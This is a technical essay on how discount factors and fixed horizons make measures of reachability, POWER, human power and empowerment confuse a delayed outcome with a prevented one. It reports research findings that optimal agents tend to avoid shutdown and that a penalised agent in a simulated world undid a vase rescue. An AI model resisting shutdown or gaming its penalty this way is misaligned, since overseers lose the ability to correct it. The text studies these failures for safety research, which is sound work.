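The possibility of delay can also change the outcome, even when no delay occurs. Rubinstein's *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (1982) analyses two players who have to agree on how to divide a pie of size 1. They take turns proposing a division until one accepts the other's proposal, with no limit on the number of rounds. Both players would rather have their share sooner.

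We can describe this impatience by giving the players discount factors d₁ and d₂, which are higher for a more patient player. Let x be the share that player 1 can secure when proposing, and y the share that player 2 can secure when proposing. Player 2 can reject an offer and get y one round later, which is worth d₂y now. Player 1 therefore has to offer d₂y and keeps the rest, so x = 1 − d₂y. The same reasoning for player 2 gives y = 1 − d₁x. Substituting the second equation into the first gives

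x = (1 − d₂)/(1 − d₁d₂)

| Discount factor of player 1 | Discount factor of player 2 | Share of player 1, who proposes first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.91 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.18 |

Going first gives a small advantage between two equally patient players with discount factors of 0.9, but a difference in patience matters much more. Although neither player can impose a division, the power to reject the other's proposal and make both wait is enough to decide who gets most of the pie.

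The solution is a *perfect equilibrium*, in which each player's plan is the best response to the other's from every point in the game onwards. This rules out threats that a player would not carry out. In this equilibrium, player 2 accepts the first offer, so nobody waits. The players' power over delay therefore can't be judged by how long they actually delay.

Rubinstein also considers players who pay a fixed cost for each round of delay, with more extreme results. If each round costs 0.01 for player 1 and 0.02 for player 2, player 1 gets the whole pie. If we swap the costs, player 1 gets only 0.01. Such a small difference seems unlikely to decide everything in a real negotiation, so the model is better evidence that patience helps than of how much it helps.

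The prediction of a single, immediate agreement can also fail when the players' choices affect what each of them earns while they disagree, as a firm's and a union's choices can during a dispute. Busch and Wen (1995) show in *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* that such a game can have many perfect equilibria. In some related models of firms and unions, the two sides agree only after a strike.

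Whether bargaining gives the players control over the outcome again depends on how we list the outcomes. In Rubinstein's model they always reach a deal, and their patience has a large effect on its terms but none on whether it happens. Similarly, a neighbour may be unable to stop a building project but able to delay it for a year, which would cost the builder £20,000. The builder should then be willing to remove a top-floor window in return for the neighbour dropping the objection, as long as removing it costs less than the delay would. The same logic can apply to a chamber such as the House of Lords, which can delay most bills but not block them.

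### When delay stays timing-only

For a process that is certain to end if nobody interferes, delay remains timing-only if four conditions hold under every policy available to the agent:

- There is only one possible ending, or the agent slows all the ways out of each state in the same proportion.
- The agent can't hold the process for ever or lower the hazard so fast that its sum is finite.
- The process resumes after a delay with the same chances as before. No deadline has passed, no new option has appeared and nobody has learned anything that would change a decision.
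- Nobody who can affect the ending would change it to avoid the delay.

Whether the third condition holds depends partly on how completely we describe a state. If there is a deadline, the state must include the date. If people learn while they wait, it must also include what they know. The fourth condition is harder to check this way, because other people may respond to what they expect the agent to do later as well as to what it does now.

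A dangerous experiment can meet all four conditions. In their paper on economic growth and existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe), Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner note that merely running such experiments sooner leaves the cumulative risk unchanged. 2PM's *On “Existential Risk and Growth”* (2026) quotes the passage. If a research programme consists of 100 experiments and each adds 0.001 to the total hazard, the total is 0.1 and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−0.1), or 9.5%, whether the programme takes ten years or fifty.

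Two changes make the pace matter. The same passage considers a hazard that rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation, perhaps because people in a hurry make more mistakes. Going slowly then makes each experiment safer. However, the world may also face dangers while it waits. *Survivorship curves and existential risk* distinguishes one-off *transition risks*, such as the risk from a new experiment, from *state risks*, which last as long as the world stays in a dangerous condition. The abstract of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), makes the related point that standing still is not safe if a risky technology already exists, because further development may bring solutions sooner.

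Suppose, for example, that the hazard each experiment adds to the total is 0.0001 times the number of experiments carried out per year. Suppose also that existing technology adds 0.002 a year until the programme is complete, and that the programme's results then remove this danger.

| Experiments per year | Years to finish | Hazard from experiments | Hazard from waiting | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
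| 10 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 11.3% |
| 5 | 20 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 8.6% |
| 2 | 50 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 11.3% |

Slowing from ten experiments a year to five lowers the chance of catastrophe, because the experiments become safer by enough to outweigh the risk from ten extra years of exposure. Slowing further to two a year cancels that gain. The safest pace is about 4.5 experiments a year, and stopping completely would make catastrophe certain eventually.

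## Why do discounted measures confuse a delayed outcome with a prevented one?

An agent can lower an event's discounted score either by postponing the event or by making it less likely. Each run adds less to the score the later the event happens, and nothing if it never happens, so someone who sees only the score can't tell what the agent did. Several measures of reachability and power work this way, and the researchers who proposed them had reasons to discount.

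### One score, two causes

Let T be the step at which a process reaches an end state, and let g be the discount factor. A run that arrives at step T has weight gᵀ, and a run that never arrives has weight zero. The average weight over all runs is the *discounted probability of arrival*. If P is the absorption probability, this average equals

P × (the average of gᵀ among the runs that arrive)

P describes the outcome and the other factor describes the timing. A lower score can come from a fall in either.

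In the hold-or-release example, a process with hazard p ends at step k with probability p(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹. Multiplying by gᵏ and adding over all k gives

score = gp / (1 − g(1 − p))

With g = 0.9, holding scores 0.47, as before, and releasing scores 0.82, even though the process is certain to end either way. A third agent prevents the end for good with probability 0.42 and otherwise releases at every step. It scores 0.58 × 0.82, or about 0.47, the same as holding.

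| Agent | Chance that the end comes | Mean wait if it comes | Score at g = 0.5 | At g = 0.9 | At g = 0.99 | At g = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always holds | 1 | 10 | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.91 | 1 |
| Always releases | 1 | 2 | 0.33 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 1 |
| Prevents the end 42% of the time, otherwise releases | 0.58 | 2 | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.58 |

When the end is something to avoid, lower scores are better. An agent that holds then scores better than one that prevents the end 42% of the time if g is 0.5, equally well if g is 0.9, and much worse if g is 0.99. The agents are the same in each of these columns.

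The timing part vanishes as g approaches 1. For g close to 1, gᵀ is roughly 1 − (1 − g)T, so the score is roughly P × (1 − (1 − g)m), where m is the mean wait among runs that arrive. With g = 0.99, this approximation gives 0.90 for holding and 0.98 for releasing, close to the exact values.

However, no single discount factor below 1 is close enough to 1 for every process. With g = 0.99 and a hazard of 0.001 per step, the process is certain to end eventually, but the score is only 0.09. An event that happens at the next step with probability 0.09, and otherwise never happens, gets about the same score.

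The score isn't a reliable guide to the average wait either. The process with hazard 1/k from step 2 onwards has an infinite average wait, but with g = 0.9 it scores 0.67, well above the 0.47 for holding. Its score is high because half of its runs end at step 2 and the very long ones hardly affect the score.

### A rival ending inside the calculation

Discounting by a factor g at each step is equivalent to giving the process a probability 1 − g of ending before each move. If g is 0.9, that probability is 0.1. The discounted probability of arrival therefore equals the ordinary probability that the process arrives before it ends.

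With g = 0.9, a live process that the agent holds has a 0.1 chance of being cut off at each step and a 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 chance of ending by itself. The probability that it ends by itself before being cut off is therefore 0.09/0.19, or 0.47. If the agent releases the process, that probability is 0.45/0.55, or 0.82. Either ending can happen first, as in the case where someone might repair the fault.

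Discounting therefore adds another possible ending to the process. If that ending really existed, an agent that can only delay would have power over the outcome, and the score would measure that power correctly. The score is wrong for a process without that ending. When the agent holds, the probability that the process ends by itself is 0.47 if there is a 10% chance at each step that someone will stop it for good, and 1 if there is no such chance.

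An imaginary cut-off makes a person's chances of reaching a goal look worse than they are, and it makes an agent's protection against a disaster look better than it is. The second error is usually more dangerous.

### Relative reachability

Some AI researchers use discounted reachability to discourage unwanted side effects. For example, a robot that has to carry a box across a room should not break a vase on the way, even if nobody mentioned the vase. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) penalize the agent when its actions make other states of the world harder to reach.

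One definition of the reachability of one state from another is the highest discounted probability of arrival that any policy can achieve. The discount factor can be 1, in which case reachability is the highest probability of ever arriving. A penalty based on whether the agent can get back to an earlier state then applies only to irreversible changes. With a discount factor below 1, the penalty also applies to changes the agent can undo, because undoing them takes time.

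*Relative reachability* compares the current state with a baseline, such as the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing. For every possible state, it measures how much less reachable that state is from the current state than from the baseline, counting any increase as zero. The penalty is the average of these reductions.

Suppose that 100 states are each one step away in the baseline and that the discount factor is 0.99, so each state has a discounted reachability of 0.99. One action makes a single state permanently unreachable and leaves the other 99 one step away, which reduces total reachability by 0.99. Another action keeps all 100 states reachable but puts each two steps away. Each state's reachability falls from 0.99 to 0.9801, so the total reduction is also 0.99. The two actions get the same penalty, although the first permanently removes an option and the second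 only delays the agent by one step. Without a discount, the total reduction would be 1 for the first action and 0 for the second.

If every action has one definite result, moving a state from n steps away to n + d steps away reduces its reachability by gⁿ(1 − gᵈ). Losing the state altogether is the limiting case, in which d is infinite and the reduction is gⁿ, so this measure treats prevention as an infinitely long delay. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of such measures, points out that the baseline's discount term is a weight in a closely related version called the *future tasks approach*. With g = 0.99, permanently losing a state that was one step away reduces reachability by 0.99, but losing one that was 200 steps away reduces it by only 0.13.

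Krakovna and colleagues found a case where this affected an agent's behaviour. In a small simulated world, a vase moves along a conveyor belt and breaks if it reaches the end. The agent earns a reward for taking the vase off the belt. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a do-nothing baseline, the agent took the vase off, collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, and the rescue meant that the broken-vase states would take longer to reach. The agent was therefore penalised until it undid the rescue. With no discount, the rescue carried no penalty, because the agent could still have broken the vase later, and the agent left the vase off the belt.

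Changing the baseline also solved the problem. When the researchers compared each action with skipping only that action, rather than with never having acted, every discounted version of the penalty worked well in the vase world. So the experiment is an example of an agent undoing something useful because its penalty treated a delay as a loss, not a general argument against discounting.

### POWER

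Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define a measure called POWER for an agent's ability to achieve many different goals. They represent a goal by a *reward function*, which gives each state a number. For each reward function, they find the highest total discounted reward the agent can earn from its current state. They then average over a range of reward functions:

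POWER = (1 − g)/g × average of (best total reward − reward of the current state)

The subtraction removes the reward for being in the current state, which the agent can't affect. The factor in front makes the weights on all future steps add up to 1, so POWER stays finite as g approaches 1.

Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in an end state has POWER 1/2, the average of one such number. An agent that can either stay where it is or move permanently to one other state has POWER 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

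In the hold-or-release example, the agent should hold if the live state has the higher reward and release if the end state does. With g = 0.9, the live state gets 0.47 of the total weight on future steps if the agent always holds and 0.09 if it always releases. The better state's reward exceeds the other's by 1/3 on average, and each state is better half the time, so the live state's POWER is 1/2 + (0.47 − 0.09)/6, or 0.56.

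Another agent moves at its next step into one of two end states, A or B. It goes to A by default, but if it tries to reach B, it succeeds with probability 0.38. Its POWER is 1/2 + 0.38/6, or about 0.56, the same as the hold-or-release agent's, although only this agent has any control over the outcome.

The tie disappears at other discount factors. The second agent's POWER is always 0.56, while the hold-or-release agent's falls to 0.51 at g = 0.99 and to 0.5 at g = 1, the value it would have if the process had already ended. Turner and colleagues explain that at a discount factor of 1, only the states an agent keeps visiting in the long run affect its POWER, so rewards collected along the way don't count. They prove that POWER changes continuously with the discount factor, so the part that comes from timing shrinks gradually to zero as g approaches 1.

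This affects how we read their best-known conclusion, that agents tend to avoid being shut down. One of their main arguments for it considers agents that maximise average reward over an unlimited future. It shows that, for most reward functions, such an agent does best by ending up somewhere other than a given end state when it has several alternatives. If shutdown is certain whatever the agent does, then on this argument it has no reason to delay shutdown. An agent that discounts future reward can still have a reason, because it may collect more reward before shutdown.

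### What delay invariance guarantees

Heitzig and Potham derive their measure of human power from explicit axioms, so we can see where the timing comes in. They start with a person's capability to attain one goal, given a model of how the person behaves, mistakes included. In simplified form, four of their requirements are:

- The capability is zero only if the person has no chance of attaining the goal.
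- It is 1 if the person has already attained the goal and less than 1 otherwise, because goals can become irrelevant over time.
- Before then, it depends only on how likely the process is to move to each next state and on the capability in those states.
- This dependence is continuous, and a higher capability in a possible next state increases the capability now.

The second requirement rules out a plain probability, because even a goal that the person is certain to attain at the next step must score less than 1. The axioms don't determine how much less, or require the reduction to be a constant factor. Heitzig and Potham use a constant discount factor because it is the simplest form that fits, and they describe this choice as pragmatic.

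Any other formula that met these requirements would also confuse delay with prevention. Suppose one option is certain to attain the person's goal in two steps, and another attains it at the next step with probability q and otherwise never does. If q is 0, the second option scores zero. If q is 1, it scores more than the first, because it attains the same goal sooner. Its score changes continuously with q, so the two options must score the same at some probability in between. With a constant discount factor, that probability equals the discount factor.

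Heitzig and Potham then combine the capabilities for all of a person's possible goals. They raise each capability to a power greater than 1 (they suggest squaring as the natural choice), add the results and take the base-2 logarithm. A person who can attain any one of k goals for certain, with no discount, has log₂ k bits of power.

One of their axioms for this step is *delay invariance*. Multiplying every capability in two situations by the same factor must not change which situation gives a person more power. For example, adding one step of waiting before both situations multiplies every capability by g. With g = 0.9 and squaring, this lowers the power in each situation by 0.30 bits, so the ranking stays the same.

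Heitzig and Potham require the same property when they combine power across people, over time and over uncertain futures. Their AI system also chooses actions according to differences between logarithms, so a delay that affects every option equally lowers all the logarithms by the same amount and leaves the choice unchanged. A threat to people's power therefore doesn't lose its influence on the system's decisions just because it is far in the future.

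But delay invariance doesn't cover a delay that affects only one of the situations being compared. Suppose a person can choose either of two goals and is certain to attain it in seven steps. With g = 0.9, each capability is 0.9⁷, or 0.48. Another person can choose either goal and has a 0.53 chance of attaining it at the next step, but no chance after that. Each capability is 0.9 × 0.53, also 0.48. Both people have −1.13 bits of power. Delaying both situations equally preserves the tie, so the axiom holds, but the measure still can't distinguish certain success in seven steps from a 0.53 chance of success in one.

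An earlier version of the measure, in Heitzig and Potham's (2025) *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, required that no state satisfying a goal could lead to another that also satisfied it. Their examples were goals consisting of end states and goals about the state of the world at one particular time. They interpreted the resulting value as the probability of attaining the goal, but this interpretation is exact only without the discount factor below 1 that their formula included.

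Goals with a date avoid some of the confusion. If the goal is for a bridge to be open on 1 June, every success comes on the same day, so the discount reduces all the chances of success by the same factor. A delay lowers the score only to the extent that it makes the bridge less likely to be open that day. The problem remains for goals made up of end states, because one person may reach the same end state much later than another.

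### Why not remove the discount?

Without a discount, a measure of this kind gives no credit for saving time. Heitzig and Potham describe a case where this matters. A person wants a robot to do either A or B, but gives the wrong instruction with probability 0.1. The robot must decide in advance how many matching instructions to require before it acts. If the instructions don't all match, the person starts again. Each instruction takes one step.

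The following table compares the discounted score, calculated from their formula with g = 0.99, to the plain probability that the robot ends up doing what the person wants.

| Matching instructions required | Chance of the right action | Average steps taken | Discounted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.891 |
| 2 | 0.988 | 2.4 | 0.964 |
| 3 | 0.9986 | 4.1 | 0.958 |
| 4 | 0.99985 | 6.1 | 0.941 |

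The discounted score is highest when the robot requires two matching instructions, so the robot asks for confirmation once. The plain probability keeps rising with each additional instruction required, so by that measure requiring one more is always better. Requiring ten matching instructions would take 29 steps on average and leave about a 1 in 3.5 billion chance of the wrong action. Requiring fifty would take about 9,700 steps.

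A discount factor very close to 1 handles this surprisingly well. Heitzig and Potham show that the best number of instructions grows without limit as the discount factor approaches 1, but only logarithmically. Even with g = 0.999999, the robot would need just six instructions.

Heitzig and Potham also discount because goals can become irrelevant, which is a persuasive reason when there is a real chance of this happening. A person who asks for an umbrella may no longer need it in an hour. The cut-off in the calculation then represents the time when the goal stops mattering, and the score is the probability that help arrives while it is still useful. But different goals lose relevance at different speeds, and Heitzig and Potham give each person a single discount factor, so a factor that suits the umbrella will make a pension look almost worthless.

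This reason for discounting applies less often to dangers than to goals. A person may stop wanting an umbrella, but few people stop minding whether their house burns down. Delaying the fire is valuable because they can live in the house for longer, but the delay makes the fire less likely only if someone may remove the danger in the meantime.

### Probability first, time second

Researchers in automated planning have developed an alternative that keeps the two quantities separate. Their usual method is to look for the policy that reaches a goal at the lowest expected cost, where the cost can be the number of steps. This fails when every policy risks entering a *dead end*, a state from which the goal is unreachable. Every policy then has an infinite expected cost, so expected cost can't be used to rank them.

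*A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012) proposes two solutions. One, applied to climbers planning an ascent of Everest, gives death an infinite cost, so no saving of time can justify a lower chance of success. It selects the policies with the highest probability of reaching the summit, then chooses the one with the lowest expected cost among the runs that succeed.

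Their other example is a traveller who has forgotten about a concert that evening in another city. A business jet would almost certainly arrive in time, but an ordinary flight with a connection is much cheaper. Missing the concert costs only the price of the ticket, so Kolobov and colleagues give failure a finite penalty and minimise the total expected cost. If reaching the goal from some state would cost at least as much as the penalty, the agent gives up and takes the penalty. A certain but very slow success then counts the same as a failure. This is reasonable for a concert, but it again fails to distinguish a delayed outcome from a prevented one.

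They illustrate the ambiguity with two actions. One costs 1 and reaches the goal with probability 0.5, but otherwise leads to a dead end. The other costs 3 and always reaches the goal. If the penalty for failure is 4, both have an expected cost of 3, so they rank equally even though only the second guarantees success. With any higher penalty, the second has the lower expected cost.

Kolobov and colleagues prove that when the penalty exceeds some finite value, the two solutions always give the same policies. They know of no principled way to find that value in advance, but a penalty of 500 was high enough for every problem in their experiments. Using it was at least ten times faster than maximising the probability first.

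Teichteil-Königsbuch (2012), in *Stochastic Safest and Shortest Path Problems*, proposed the same order of priorities in the same year and tested whether discounting could replace it. In two standard planning problems, discounting found the right policy once the discount factor reached about 0.95 in one and 0.3 in the other. A planner could not have known either threshold beforehand.

If the score is the discounted probability of arrival, such a threshold always exists for a process with finitely many states and actions. The approximation P × (1 − (1 − g)m) shows why. As g approaches 1, any difference in P eventually outweighs the timing term, so timing affects the ranking only among policies with the same P. But the threshold may be very high. Suppose one policy always reaches a goal, taking 10 steps on average, and another takes 2 steps on average but fails once in a thousand attempts.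 The first policy scores higher only if the discount factor is above 0.99987.

When failures have different costs, a high discount factor may not help. Teichteil-Königsbuch designed a grid in which an agent can take one of two routes to a goal, and doors along both routes may close for good. The first route is more likely to succeed, but if its doors close, every later move costs 4, compared with 2 on the second route. Two standard algorithms that minimised discounted cost, with a discount factor above 0.99, failed to find the policy most likely to reach the goal. A higher discount factor gives more weight to the endless costs after a failure, so it favours the route where failure costs less.

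Comparing the probability of the end first and the mean wait second separates all three agents in the first table. The agent that holds has a probability of 1 and a mean wait of 10, the one that releases has 1 and 2, and the one that prevents the end 42% of the time has 0.58 and 2. If the agents want to avoid the end, we prefer lower probabilities and then longer waits, so the third agent ranks first, the holding agent second and the releasing agent third.

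The mean wait is comparable only between policies with the same probability of reaching the outcome, because it leaves out the runs that never reach it. Suppose the agent always holds, but somebody cancels the process if it is still running after five steps. The mean wait among runs that reach the original ending falls from 10 steps to 2.8, because the cancellation removes the slow runs from the average without making any run reach that ending sooner.

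### How much probability is time worth?

The weakness of this approach is that even a tiny gain in probability outweighs any delay. If one policy succeeds with probability 0.990 in two steps and another with probability 0.991 in a million steps, the second ranks higher. For the robot that waits for matching instructions, there is no best number to require, because requiring one more always raises the probability of the right action. Freire, Delgado and Reis (2019), in *An Exact Algorithm to Make a Trade-Off between Cost and Probability*, object that such criteria don't really establish a compromise between probability and cost.

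They use a score with a separate reward for success. If every step costs 1, a version of it is

score = discounted probability of arrival + K × P

where K is a number greater than 1. This condition ensures that any run that reaches the goal is better than any run that doesn't, however long it takes. The first term can vary only between 0 and 1, which limits how much success an agent can give up to save time. Freire and colleagues show that a policy with a lower probability of success can win only if its probability is more than K/(K + 1) of the other's. With K = 9, the agent never gives up as much as a tenth of its chance of success, however much time it would save.

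With g = 0.99 and K = 9, the robot would require three matching instructions, one more than with discounting alone. In the hold-or-release example, with g = 0.9 and K = 9, holding scores 9.47 and releasing scores 9.82. The agent that prevents the end 42% of the time scores 5.69, so it no longer ties with holding, but an agent that prevents the end 3.5% of the time and otherwise releases does. The new score still doesn't distinguish delay from prevention, but K limits the size of the error.

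The best policy under this score can also depend on how much time has passed. Early on, the agent may accept a slightly lower chance of success for a faster route. As time passes, the discounted term shrinks and there is less to gain from hurrying. Freire and colleagues prove that once the accumulated cost passes a certain threshold, the best policy is to maximise the probability of success first and consider cost only to break ties. A planner therefore has to track the accumulated cost as well as the current state, which can take a lot of memory.

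## Why does empowerment depend on how far ahead it looks?

Empowerment measures how much information an agent's actions can carry to a later state of the world, so its value depends on how much later that state is. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, who introduced the measure in 2005, let the agent take a fixed number of actions before the state is measured. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) defines *n-step empowerment* as the channel capacity from a sequence of n actions to the state n steps later. The agent chooses the whole sequence in advance and carries it out without reacting to what it observes on the way.

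As with single actions, if every sequence of actions has one definite result, n-step empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the agent can be in after n steps. The agent achieves this capacity by selecting one sequence that leads to each of those states, then choosing among these sequences with equal probability. This makes the final state as uncertain as possible for anyone who doesn't know which sequence the agent chose.

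Salge and colleagues describe a maze of 100 squares in which an agent can move one square in any of four directions or stay where it is. There are 3,125 sequences of five actions, but many of them end on the same square. From the most confined squares the agent can reach 11 squares in five steps, so its 5-step empowerment there is 3.46 bits. From the best-connected squares it can reach 46, which gives 5.52 bits.

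With a horizon of one step, only the walls next to the agent affect its empowerment, so it can be as empowered in a small locked room as in an open field. With a horizon of 100 steps, the agent can reach all 100 squares from any starting square, so its empowerment is log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits, everywhere. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", because an agent that can do everything has no reason to prefer one place to another.

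The differences between squares at shorter horizons are therefore differences in timing. An agent in a corner can eventually reach all the same squares as an agent in the middle, but it takes longer. Measuring these differences is useful for an agent that wants to be well placed for whatever comes next, but less useful for finding out which outcomes the agent controls.

### The score of an agent that controls only timing

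In the hold-or-release example, the state after n steps is either live or ended. The process is still live with probability 0.9ⁿ if the agent has always held and 0.5ⁿ if it has always released. Every other sequence gives a probability in between, which the agent could also produce by choosing at random between always holding and always releasing. Those sequences therefore can't add to the capacity, and we can leave them out.

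The uncertainty about an event with probability p, in bits, is H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). After four steps, the process is live with probability 0.656 if held and 0.0625 if released. Suppose the agent holds throughout with probability 0.457 and otherwise releases throughout. Then:

- The overall probability that the process is live is 0.457 × 0.656 + 0.543 × 0.0625 = 0.334, so the uncertainty is H(0.334) = 0.919 bits.
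- For someone who knows what the agent did, the average uncertainty is 0.457 × H(0.656) + 0.543 × H(0.0625) = 0.608 bits.
- The mutual information is 0.919 − 0.608 = 0.311 bits.

No other mixture gives more, so this is the 4-step empowerment. The exact mixture makes little difference, since choosing to hold or release with equal probability gives 0.309 bits.

| Horizon | Chance still live if held | Chance still live if released | Empowerment in bits |
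|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.43 | 0.004 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.001 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.000001 | 0.07 |
| 50 | 0.005 | almost 0 | 0.003 |

After one step, the state is weak evidence of what the agent did, because a released process has an even chance of still being live. After four steps, the state is stronger evidence, because a released process has almost certainly ended while a held one is probably still live. After 50 steps, both have almost certainly ended, so the state gives hardly any information about what the agent did. Empowerment therefore makes the agent look moderately powerful at middle horizons and powerless in the limit, although its abilities are the same throughout.

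An agent that can move into either of two end states at its first step has one bit of empowerment at every horizon, because the process stays in whichever state the agent chooses.

The horizon can also change which of two agents ranks higher. One agent from the discussion of POWER ends up in A by default and reaches B with probability 0.38 if it tries. It has 0.23 bits of empowerment at every horizon. The hold-or-release agent scores lower at a horizon of one step, higher from two steps to eight, and lower again from nine onwards. Someone who used a horizon of five would conclude that the hold-or-release agent was more powerful, even though it has no control over which outcome occurs.

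A fixed horizon works like an imaginary deadline, much as a discount factor works like an imaginary chance that the process will be cut off at each step. If someone really were going to cancel the process after four steps, the agent would have 0.31 bits of control over whether the process ended on its own before then. Without that deadline, the same 0.31 bits measure only the agent's control over when the process ends.

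The horizon also affects what an agent that seeks empowerment will do. Salge and colleagues equate zero empowerment with death, and point out that an agent that maximises empowerment therefore has a drive to avoid dying. In the hold-or-release example, empowerment is zero once the process has ended, so such an agent would want to hold. But empowerment while the process is live is 0.31 bits at a horizon of four and only 0.003 bits at a horizon of 50. If holding carried even a small penalty, an agent with the longer horizon might not postpone an end that was coming anyway.

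### How researchers choose a horizon

The choice of horizon often depends on computing power, because the number of action sequences grows exponentially with the horizon. *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022) uses a horizon of five steps, which lets an agent take neighbouring rooms into account and keeps the calculation manageable. With nine actions available at each step, there are 59,049 sequences. *Accelerating Empowerment Computation with UCT Tree Search* (2018) mentions earlier work with 12 actions and a horizon of 15. That makes about 15 quadrillion sequences, so the earlier work evaluated only a random sample.

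Empowerment can fail to measure an agent's control over the outcome when the horizon is short. Salge and colleagues discuss a grid with a box that the agent can push. The box affects the agent's empowerment only when the agent can reach it within the horizon. Similarly, an agent might choose now between two end states that it will reach 22 steps later, with the process looking the same until then whichever it chose. This agent has complete control over the outcome, but its empowerment is zero at every horizon below 22.

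Tiomkin, Polani and Tishby (2017), in *Control Capacity of Partially Observable Dynamic Systems in Continuous Time*, suggest that the process itself may provide a horizon. They study linear systems in continuous time, where random noise disturbs the system and the agent's control signal has limited power. For very short horizons, control capacity grows in proportion to the horizon. As the horizon grows without limit, the capacity approaches a finite value if the agent's sensor is perfect, but falls to zero if the sensor is noisy, because in their model the noise accumulates over time.

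Tiomkin and colleagues then simulated three systems with *time constants* of 3, 1.3 and 0.6 seconds. The time constant describes how quickly a system responds to a signal. For each system, the capacity peaked clearly at a particular horizon, which was shorter for systems that responded faster. They explain that the effects of old inputs fade in such systems, so only a limited stretch of the control signal has much effect on the final state.

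The hold-or-release example also has a characteristic horizon, since its empowerment peaks at four steps. If we divided each step into ten shorter ones without changing how fast the process runs, the peak would move to between 40 and 50 of the new steps. Using the peak as the horizon is therefore less arbitrary, because the horizon no longer depends on the units. But an agent that controls only timing also looks most powerful at that horizon. The peak doesn't have this drawback in the simulations, because the systems there have no end states and their agents can keep steering until the last moment.

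Another approach is to combine many horizons. In *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment*, Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2025) define *discounted empowerment* as a weighted sum of the empowerments at successive horizons, where each weight is a constant multiple of the one before. To prepare an agent for tasks it had not yet been given, they first rewarded it for being in states with high empowerment. They then trained it to reach a particular square in a grid, and repeated this for every possible goal.

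Agents prepared in this way learned faster than agents trained from scratch. With a single horizon, the benefit was smaller when the horizon was short or too long. At a horizon of 32 steps, empowerment was about the same across most of the grid, as in the maze. With discounted empowerment, the weighting factor made little difference, and Schneider and colleagues set it to 0.95 throughout.

This is good evidence that they could avoid tuning the horizon for that purpose. But when the aim is to measure control, the weighting factor can matter a great deal. Suppose we divide the sum by the total weight, so that an agent with one bit at every horizon scores one bit. The hold-or-release agent then scores 0.23 bits with a factor of 0.8, 0.14 with 0.95 and 0.04 with 0.99. With a factor of 0.8, it gets about the same score as the agent that can reach B with probability 0.38.

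### Stopping at a random time

Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, use a random horizon instead. They look at the state after t steps with probability (1 − g)gᵗ, where g is the discount factor and t starts at 0. The average horizon is g/(1 − g), which is one step when g is 0.5 and 19 steps when g is 0.95.

They also replace fixed sequences of actions with *skills*. A skill is a policy, so it can react to what happens along the way. The agent selects one at the start and follows it until the stopping time. Empowerment is then the capacity from the choice of skill to the state at the stopping time.

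In the hold-or-release example, the probability that the process has ended by the stopping time is the discounted probability of arrival. With g = 0.9, this is 0.47 if the agent holds and 0.82 if it releases. Empowerment measures how well an observer could tell from a single run whether the agent held or released.

Ji and colleagues also consider an agent that moves at its first step into any one of K end states. Its empowerment is g log₂ K bits. The factor g appears because, with probability 1 − g, the stopping time comes before the agent has moved, and the state then contains no information about its choice.

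| Discount factor | Hold-or-release agent | Agent that chooses between two end states |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.11 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.99 |

As g approaches 1, the hold-or-release agent's score falls to zero and the score of the agent that chooses between two end states rises to one bit, so the measure separates the two kinds of control. When g is below 1, the measure does not separate them. If the agent that chooses between end states has to wait 22 steps to reach either one, its score with g = 0.9 is 0.9²², or 0.10 bits. The hold-or-release agent has the same score, although it has no control over which outcome occurs and the other agent has complete control.

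The random horizon is practical as well as convenient for proofs. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) note that earlier researchers disagreed about how to sample the future state, and train their own agents on pairs of states separated by random intervals of this kind. Their method works in environments with far too many states to list, including a survival game in which agents learned to build shelters at night.

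### Empowerment as a saving of time

*The Geometry of Empowerment* also expresses empowerment in terms of hitting times. Suppose an agent repeatedly starts from the same state, follows a skill until the random stopping time, and records the state it has reached. We choose a target state and count the attempts until one stops there.

If the agent picks a new skill at random for each attempt, and a proportion q of attempts stop at the target, it needs 1/q attempts on average. If it uses the same skill every time, and a proportion r of attempts stop there, it needs 1/r on average. Committing to that skill therefore reduces the logarithm of the expected hitting time, counted in attempts, by log₂(r/q). The mutual information between the skill and the final state is the average of this reduction over all the skills and final states that occur. Empowerment is the highest value this average can take,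 which the agent reaches with the best possible set of skills.

In the hold-or-release example, let g be 0.9, and let the agent release with probability 0.52 and hold otherwise. This mixture achieves the capacity.

| Final state | Average attempts with a random skill | If always releasing | If always holding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ended | 1.53 | 1.22 | 2.11 |
| Still live | 2.88 | 5.50 | 1.90 |

Committing to release makes "ended" quicker to find and "still live" slower, and committing to hold does the opposite. The gains outweigh the losses because each skill mostly produces the state it makes quicker to find. Averaged over all four combinations, the saving is 0.10 bits, which matches the capacity.

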